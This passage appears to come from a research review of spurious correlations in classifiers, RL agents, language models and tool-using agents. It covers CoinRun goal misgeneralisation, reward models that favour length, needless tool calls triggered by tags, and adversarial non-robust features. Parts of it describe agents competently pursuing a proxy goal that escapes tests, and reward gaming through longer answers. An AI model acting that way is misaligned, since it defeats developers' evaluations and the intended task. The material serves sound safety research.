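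People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Many answers, from both people and networks, matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, the shape made up 95.9% of people's answers, 22.1% of ResNet-50's, and between 17.2% and 42.9% of those from the other three networks.

The researchers then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. But on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct label was among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the usual network.

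Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the tests with conflict images on three grounds. The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of local shape. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

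Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which disrupts local shape too, it kept only 28%. People kept 76% with the 6-by-6 grid, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%, so the weakness was not built into the network's design.

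The treatments were not equally strong, though. By the paper's measurements, a nearly identical filter left about half the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The two experiments also measure different things, because a network that can use either shape or texture may perform well without texture and still classify by texture when they conflict.

Burgert and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that these networks largely ignore shape. But flaws in the conflict images can't easily explain why retraining raised the share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, because both versions of the network saw the same images. The training data evidently affected which feature the network relied on.

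### CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards for the results of its actions. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing such agents. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, its only source of reward. The software can generate any number of levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

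In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

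The rate at which an agent collects the coin can hide this, because an agent can run into the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The replication suggests that this small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, a second part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different cues from the same training.

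Other games produced other substitutes for the intended goal:

- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape.
- Agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

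A few exceptions in training can prevent the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But no fixed amount of variety is enough for every task. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. In Waterbirds, exceptions made up 5% of the training images, and the network still did badly on them at test time.

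### Why competent pursuit of the wrong goal is different

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. "Goal" here means whatever the agent's behaviour appears to aim at.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two explanations of the path an agent takes in the new environment. The agent may be pursuing some goal, or it may be following a fixed policy that isn't optimised for any goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible goals or policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low but the path is more probable under the goal explanation.

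They checked this definition in a small grid maze. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went efficiently to the goal's former location. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had only memorised a route and moved at random once it left that route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun is based on observed behaviour and on experiments like the one with the passable wall.

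The distinction matters because an agent that has lost its skill can cause accidents, while one that keeps its skill can bring about outcomes that clumsy behaviour would rarely reach. Langosco and colleagues argue that these outcomes could be arbitrarily bad. Failure is also harder to notice when the agent keeps its skill. The CoinRun agent would score well on a test that recorded only whether it survived and finished the level. A drop in a classifier's accuracy doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, because a wrong label could come from a poor ability to recognise objects or from competent use of the wrong feature.

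Correcting the reward would not have helped either, since CoinRun already rewarded only the coin. The problem was that the training levels always placed the coin at the end. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's training history can predict which goal it will pursue in a new environment. It studies agents trained on one goal object or on two in succession, because developers now train leading AI systems in several stages.

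### Vision-language and multimodal models

Researchers still use Waterbirds and CelebA to compare remedies, often with the same network architecture. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, tests ResNet-50 on both. Newer vision-language models learn from millions or billions of captioned web images, which are varied enough that they might not contain many of the correlations found in a narrow dataset.

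Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They used the models "zero-shot", meaning without further training on the task. Each model chose the written description, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", that best matched the image.

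On CelebA, models in the SigLIP family averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, more than twice the figure for the ResNet-50 trained with ERM. This suggests that broad training helps, but the comparison isn't like for like, because the SigLIP models were never fitted to CelebA's skewed sample.

UrbanCars was harder. Its images combine a car with a background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Models must tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and the second object can mislead them. Sarridis and colleagues measured the correlation between the ranking of models by accuracy and their ranking by size or by amount of training data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

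| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 cases. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 cases and lower in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points. They present this as a reduction, but the results are so evenly split and variable that it is safer to conclude that size had no reliable effect.

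They also credit careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points. That figure compares average scores for models trained on one curated dataset (78.7%) and on an unfiltered one of similar size (54.1%). The two groups contain different kinds of model, and models trained on another curated dataset of similar size, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, averaged only 49.7%. Selection seems to matter, but we can't attribute the whole 25-point gap to it.

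Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words, also rely on cues. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) note in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds and CelebA no longer challenge these models zero-shot, so they built a method for finding harder cues. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue appears. The researchers ask the model whether the object is present and compare its answers for the top-ranked and bottom-ranked photographs. They do this separately for photographs with and without the object, and report the cue with the largest effect.

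These are the results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, averaged over types of object:

| Model | Object present, cue present: says yes | Object present, cue absent: says yes | Object absent, cue present: says yes | Object absent, cue absent: says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
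| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model missed more objects when the cue was absent and reported more objects that weren't there when the cue was present. The figures are for the strongest cue found for each object, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. Hosseini and colleagues also caution against using the figures to rank models.

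Because these are real photographs, those without the cue may be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual setting or a partly hidden object. In a more direct test, the researchers deleted the parts of each image that showed the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. Images with missing parts are unlike those in ordinary use, which probably raises both figures, but the difference between them suggests that the model used the surroundings to identify the object.

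In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-4o's mistakes on existing tests of image understanding for ones that a cue might explain. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" in a sunny scene. They then generated images with and without each suspected cue, and kept a case only if the cue reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

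This produced 124 questions, on which all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's score is low partly because the questions were selected from its own errors. The result for o3, a reasoning model not used in the selection, is more informative. It scored 29.0% on these questions and 50.0% on generated images that contained the cues, but 85.5% on randomly chosen questions from the same tests. Even this gap may overstate the effect of the cues, because questions that GPT-4o got wrong are likely to be harder in other ways.

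Training on broad data therefore seems to have reduced models' reliance on some familiar cues without ending their reliance on cues in general, and greater model size has not reliably helped. These findings may not hold for the largest models of 2026. Sarridis and colleagues tested models only up to 3.6 billion parameters, the newest model in the SpurLens tests has 9 billion, and Yang and colleagues' newest models date from 2025.

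These experiments also don't measure how common unplanted cues are. Yang and colleagues' 124 cases make up about 1% of the 11,225 errors they started from, but that isn't an estimate of how often cues cause errors, because GPT-4o did the first round of sorting and any cue it failed to recognise in its own mistakes dropped out before a person looked.

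## Experiments on false cues in language models and tool-using agents

False cues in text can be as subtle as word order. They can affect which label a language model chooses, the full answers it writes and, when the model works as an agent, whether it searches the web or runs a program. Researchers test for such cues by planting them in the training data, much as they did with backgrounds in bird images.

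### Grammar as a cue to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models infer a prompt's topic from its grammar. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" and "When was Mozart born?" both follow the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle, though only the first is about geography.

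A template becomes tied to a subject area when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole, so that P(template | subject) is much larger than P(template). Suppose a tenth of the training questions are about geography, and 60% of those follow the template, compared with 2% of the rest. Then 7.8% of all questions follow the template, and 77% of those are about geography, so a model could guess the subject quite well from the grammar alone.

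To control this link completely, Shaib and colleagues built a training set from T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia stored as pairs, such as Paris and France. Their 21,606 examples cover 17 kinds of relation, including a place's country, a person's occupation and a work's genre. Each relation had a single template of its own. For example, the country template produced "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the relation.

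They fine-tuned (trained further) OLMo 2, a family of open models, on these sentences and asked the models to supply the second half of each pair. Each pair appeared both in its own relation's template and in a template that belonged to another relation. The sentences also came in five versions: the wording used in training, synonyms, antonyms, random words with the right parts of speech, and a paraphrase with different grammar. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models, with accuracy in the pair's own template first and in another relation's template second:

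| Version of the sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Nonsense | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the training wording, accuracy fell by an average of 51 points across these three models and the three versions without instruction tuning, and larger models did no better.

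The paper opens with a nonsense question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model still replied "France". This example is not typical, because the models completed at most 28% of the nonsense sentences correctly. Using the right template didn't help. These sentences keep the grammar and remove only the meaning, so grammar alone can't have been producing the answers.

The antonyms are better evidence that grammar can override meaning, because the models did almost as well with them as with synonyms. But even the antonym sentences don't all reverse the original meaning. Some do, for example by stating that two things rarely connect, but in one, a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" its country, a double negative that means roughly the same as the original.

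The vague wording also makes the fall in accuracy harder to interpret. A sentence about a "fundamental association" doesn't specify whether the missing word is a country, a capital or a type of place, so in training the template was the main clue to which of these the model should supply. When the researchers put Catalonia into the template for types of thing, a model answered "province" instead of "Spain". The researchers counted this as an error, though it is a sensible reply. The experiment therefore shows that models readily learn to use grammar when little else identifies the task, but it is weaker evidence that they would follow grammar when the words clearly indicate a different task.

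Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same reliance in finished models, using prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. Because they could not know which templates each model had been trained on with which inputs, they counted a template as familiar for an input if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model answered incorrectly. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and compared the two groups on a task that involved judging the mood of tweets. GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar templates and 36% with unfamiliar ones, and OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) scored 85% and 48%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

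This way of sorting would produce a gap even in a model that had learned nothing about grammar. A model that has just answered a prompt wrongly is likely to get it wrong again after a small change of wording, whatever caused the first error. The samples may also be tiny. Llama's scores on the four reworded versions of the familiar templates are all multiples of one sixth, which would fit as few as six prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. They also report that such associations can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

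### Which of two features a model learns

In informal experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned a language model to separate code from prose, using training data in which all the code contained Spanish and all the prose was in English. The model learned to tell the languages apart instead. Either distinction would fit the training data, so only tests on Spanish prose and English code could show which one the model had learned.

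They repeated the test with 37 features in 663 pairs, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They scored each pair by the log odds that the trained classifier gave to one feature's answer over the other's, averaged over the two kinds of text in which the features conflict. Most of the scores fitted a simple rule in which each feature has a numerical strength and the expected score for a pair is the difference between the two strengths. A difference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. Strengths calculated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92% of the time.

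Both features in a pair predict the training label perfectly, so strength measures something close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. Features that affect every word, such as the language or replacing letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A developer who trains a lie detector on emotional truths and unemotional lies may therefore get an emotion detector. In one example, the classifier confidently labelled a passage about the tides "not emotional" although every sentence in it was false.

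A single number per feature doesn't fully explain which feature a model learns. The model learned mood when confident texts were cheerful and hesitant texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of training runs produced a model that used neither and gave the same answer to almost every text.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely more on that feature, but it barely affected linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

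These experiments deserve less confidence than their number suggests. A person designed them, but AI systems wrote the texts and carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher responsible thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the probability that the overall account was right at about 80%.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

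Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers or on people's preferences. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three such methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

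The researchers planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and tested the models on ordinary questions. In some datasets, the right answers always contained an irrelevant item, such as a date. Others covered only a narrow part of the task, such as sums whose answers lay between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy with the pattern in 10% and then 90% of training examples, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

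| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: the chosen reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Document questions: the answer comes late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Document questions: right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Mathematics: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
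| Mathematics: right answers contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |

More contamination often did not lower accuracy, and sometimes accuracy rose. By far the largest drop came from training in which almost every preferred reply was "no answer". This is closer to a general bias toward one reply than to a false cue, since nothing in the question signals that reply. We can learn almost nothing from two further tasks, on following instructions about sentence endings, because most of the models scored near zero at either level of contamination.

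Shuieh and colleagues trained models more heavily with supervised fine-tuning than with DPO, so their results don't show that DPO itself is better at resisting spurious correlations. The supervised runs went through the data three times, compared with once for DPO, and used a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) nearly seven times as high. DPO may have kept its accuracy because it changed the models less. Shuieh and colleagues' recommendation to match the method to the task is reasonable.

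Accuracy is also an indirect measure here of how much a model relies on the planted pattern. A model that has learned to put a needless date into every answer can still answer correctly. The steady scores in the rows for dates and common words therefore don't show that the models ignored the pattern.

### Reward models and the length of answers

Many developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like any other classifier, the reward model can learn a false cue. Length is a likely one, because longer answers are often more complete. Shuieh and colleagues note that preference training sometimes teaches a model little except to write longer answers.

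A modest correlation can have a large effect when a reward model extrapolates from it. Reward models commonly treat the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose people prefer an answer 65% of the time when it is 100 words longer than the alternative. A reward model that used only length would fit this by scoring the longer answer ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, points higher. If its score rises linearly with length, an answer that is 500 words longer gets 3.1 extra points, and the model predicts that people will prefer it 96% of the time, even though people may never have compared answers that differed this much in length.

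When a language model is rewarded for longer answers, training pushes it to keep lengthening them until they get worse, which produces the cases in which length is a misleading cue. This distribution shift comes from the optimisation and needs no change in the outside world. By contrast, an image classifier that relies on backgrounds may encounter few unusual ones.

Reward models can also learn cues other than length. The experiments on pairs of features included reward models trained on preferences in which the better answers also had a particular style. When classifiers had relied on a style feature over the other feature in the pair, the reward models generally did too.

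### Agents that search for the wrong reason

An agent can make a bad decision and still reach the right answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which a search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, for which a calculation in Python helps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of which tool it used.

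In each training run, the researchers attached one tag to every factual question and left the mathematics questions alone. One tag imitated a label from a web index, another was the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of them indicates whether a question needs a search. Afterwards, the researchers gave the agents mathematics questions with and without the tag and compared how often they searched the web:

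| Tag | DeepMath (harder problems): without tag → with tag | GSM8K (school problems): without tag → with tag |
|---|---|---|
| Web index | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer markers | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Adding a tag at test time raised searches by up to 39.2 percentage points in agents trained with tags, and by at most 1.8 points in agents trained on the same questions without them. Because the question was otherwise identical, the increase directly measures reliance on the tag, with less confounding than in most comparisons between photographs.

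A test of final answers can miss this fault, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. With the web-index tag, the agent searched far more often on DeepMath, but its accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 54.0% without the tag. On GSM8K, it searched in about 40% of cases, and its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

The reward could fail to penalize the fault for the same reason. The agent's expected reward is the probability that it picks each tool times the probability that it then answers correctly, summed over the available tools. If it would answer correctly 84% of the time with or without a search, its expected reward is 0.84 however often it searches, so the reward does not discourage searching. In these runs, there were also no tagged mathematics questions during training, so the agent could not learn that the tag could mislead it.

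The fault can reduce accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the answer markers and 93.4% without them, though the markers made no difference to the agent trained without tags. Even when the answers stay right, needless searches waste time and money.

#### When the agent learned the cue

The researchers also did the reverse, putting tags that suggest programming, such as a Python notebook header, on the mathematics questions. These tags had little effect on the agent's use of Python for factual questions. The largest increase in Python use on factual questions from the training source was 5.2 points, and the same tag raised Python use by 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags.

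Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's competence with each tool. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent had learned to use search well but had made little progress with Python, so a tag had no useful Python habit to trigger.

Another explanation was that the programming tags were weaker cues. To separate the two explanations, the researchers swapped the tags. Programming tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. Search-related tags on the mathematics questions raised needless use of Python by at most 2.2 points. It seems that a tag caused a large rise in needless tool use only if the agent was good at using the tool and the tag suited that tool. A tag that mentions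 a web index presumably works better because the pretrained model already connects those words with searching.

The conclusion about competence rests on comparing one tool that the agent mastered with one that it didn't. Search and Python differ in many other ways, which could also explain the result. A stronger test would measure the effect of the same tag at several points while the agent was learning to use a single tool.

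The correlation also had to be strong. In the answer-marker experiment, the researchers varied the share of tagged training questions that were paired with search. At 80%, the tag still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. The habit therefore persisted when a fifth of the tagged questions were exceptions, whereas in CoinRun a few exceptions greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The exact threshold is uncertain because each condition had only one training run.

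#### Rewarding the choice of tool

To remove the effect, the researchers added a penalty for needless tool calls. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. If so, the agent lost half a point for that call, so a correct answer with two needless calls scored zero, the same as a wrong answer with none.

On every mathematics test, the penalty cut searches to 0.3% or less, with or without the tag, and agents trained with it were more accurate when the tag was present than agents trained without it. But an agent that had simply stopped searching would also do well on these questions. Such an agent should do worse on factual questions, and the researchers report no results for the penalty there, so they haven't shown that the agents learned when to search. The penalty also depends on the judge, which could itself rely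 on false cues.

### From small experiments to frontier systems

None of these experiments planted a cue in a model as capable as the leading systems of 2026. The tool-using agent had 7 billion parameters and was trained for only 30 steps. Its training data were also far more regular than most real data, because every question of one kind carried a tag. The grammar experiment similarly used a single template for each relation. A 70% correlation had no effect, which suggests that weaker regularities in a large, mixed dataset might have little effect.

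The experiments on pairs of features give another reason for caution. When the researchers added examples that broke the correlation, the number of such examples mattered more than their share of the data. A frontier developer's training set is so large that even rare exceptions may be numerous. If the finding holds at that scale, these exceptions would protect large models from many cues that mislead small ones. They would offer less protection in narrow later stages of training, such as when a developer teaches a model to use a new tool from a few thousand similar tasks.

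Little evidence suggests that greater capability alone solves the problem. The OLMo models did not become less dependent on templates as they grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters. Shuieh and colleagues saw hints that larger models were more robust, but called them inconclusive. In the experiments on pairs of features, the safety-related features, most clearly harmful advice, became stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters. The tool experiment suggests that capability may instead make the problem worse, because the agent picked up the cue only for the tool it had mastered. If that pattern is general, improving an agent could give it more habits that a stray tag could trigger.

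The testing method, at least, carries over to frontier systems. Anyone who can see an agent's tool calls can give it the same question with and without a tag and compare the number of searches. They don't need to know anything about its training data, but they do have to think of the right tag.

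## Experiments on signals that people cannot see

Besides visible features such as tags, backgrounds and word order, models can rely on signals that people can't perceive and so wouldn't think to test for. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model misclassify them.

Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by the huge number of values in an image or by statistical flukes in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that they arise because models use patterns that predict the label, even in new images, but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image.

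### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of +1 or −1 and some ρ > 0, a feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ.

To define robustness, they imagine an adversary who can change each input by any δ from a permitted set, usually changes too small for people to notice. A feature is γ-robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) is at least γ even when the adversary picks the most damaging δ for each input. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary data, but the adversary can push this average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

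A simplified example shows how a feature can be accurate, invisible and fragile. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, as in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Every value is on average 0.01 above the midpoint in one class and 0.01 below it in the other. Nobody could see this difference, but the sum of all the values indicates the right class about 99% of the time. If an adversary shifts every value by 0.02 towards the other class, the sum is right only about 1% of the time.

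Suppose the classes also differ in a visible patch of 30 values, each 0.1 above or below the midpoint. Classifying by the patch's sum is also right about 99% of the time, but the same adversary can reduce this only to 96%. Nothing in ERM favors the patch, because both features predict the training labels equally well.

The invisible feature's link to the label is as stable as the patch's in every environment where brightness is recorded in the same way, so the feature isn't necessarily spurious. But the link can break without an adversary. If a new camera made every value 0.02 brighter, a model that used the full sum would assign nearly every image to the brighter class and be right only about half the time, while a model that used the patch would still be right about 98% of the time.

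### A training set with labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the right answer. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, such as a dog, they chose a target class, such as "frog".
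3. They altered the picture very slightly so that the classifier labelled it "frog". To a person, it still showed a dog.
4. They put the altered picture into a new training set with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog became a "frog". They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

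| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the experiment in the last row, a model that learned what the pictures visibly show would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier scored 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to recognise real frogs.

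This would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that scored higher on ordinary pictures.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They started with a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which replaces each training example with the permitted alteration that most increases the model's error. They then made pictures that kept mainly the features this classifier used. A network trained on those pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better than usual, which suggested that the usual vulnerability came partly from the data and not only from the training method.

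### What survived the replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the result with the mislabelled pictures, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Most of the disagreement was about what the result meant.

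One worry was that the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a frog's shape. With random targets, the visible content starts out unrelated to the new label, so even a faint trace would help a classifier predict that label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures, well above chance. The total accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, but Goh compares the score with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure, so the leak matters more than his comparison suggests. On the fixed-target set, the same method scored 6.8%, below chance, so the fixed-target result doesn't seem to depend on leaked visible features.

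A model can also learn from wrong labels on unaltered pictures. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on such pictures, all wrongly labeled using another model's errors, and it still did well on the ordinary test set. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, suggest how this could work. If the first model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the second model then learns the same association from that label. Since the background is visible, success with wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that a model used an invisible signal. The inference in the original experiment also needs the alterations to be too small to change anything visible, which is why Goh's test was important.

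*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time, about as often as standard ones, but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new classifier gave the correct label only 2.5% of the time. It gave the shifted label (such as "frog" for a dog) 75.9% of the time, because it had learned what the pictures visibly showed.

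He also tested standard alterations. When he limited how much each pixel could change, the new classifier gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the invisible signal. When he instead limited the total size of the change, it gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, 33.2% to 27.3%. The way the researcher makes the alterations therefore affects how much a model learns from invisible features when visible ones compete with them.

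Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense, in which a network had to tell black squares from white ones. A simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. But a tenth of the training labels were wrong, and the network fitted nearly all of them. This overfitting made it so vulnerable that a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image.

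He also objected that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can invent another that has the same value on every natural image but changes greatly on slightly altered ones, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* makes a related point by describing "contaminated" features, which combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but answer that these could not produce the fixed-target result. An adversary would flip only the useless part, so the new classifier would learn to attach the wrong label to the useful part and would fail on natural images.

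They also say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They argue that removing the other causes would therefore not eliminate adversarial examples.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, challenged even the word "useful". They argued that a truly useful feature should help under many methods of learning, not only when a model is trained to predict labels. They built one set of pictures that contained only robust features and another that contained only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways:

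- predicting labels, as usual;
- matching different versions of the same picture (contrastive learning);
- filling in hidden parts of a picture;
- removing added noise, as image generators do.

They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on the original pictures. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. In Ilyas and colleagues' work, which used only ordinary label training, the corresponding ratios were nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts" because they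 work only within one method of learning.

They also found that training on robust features gave less protection than it had seemed to. Under a stronger attack, one ordinary classifier trained on such pictures was right only 12.4% of the time, and networks trained by the other methods had almost no protection.

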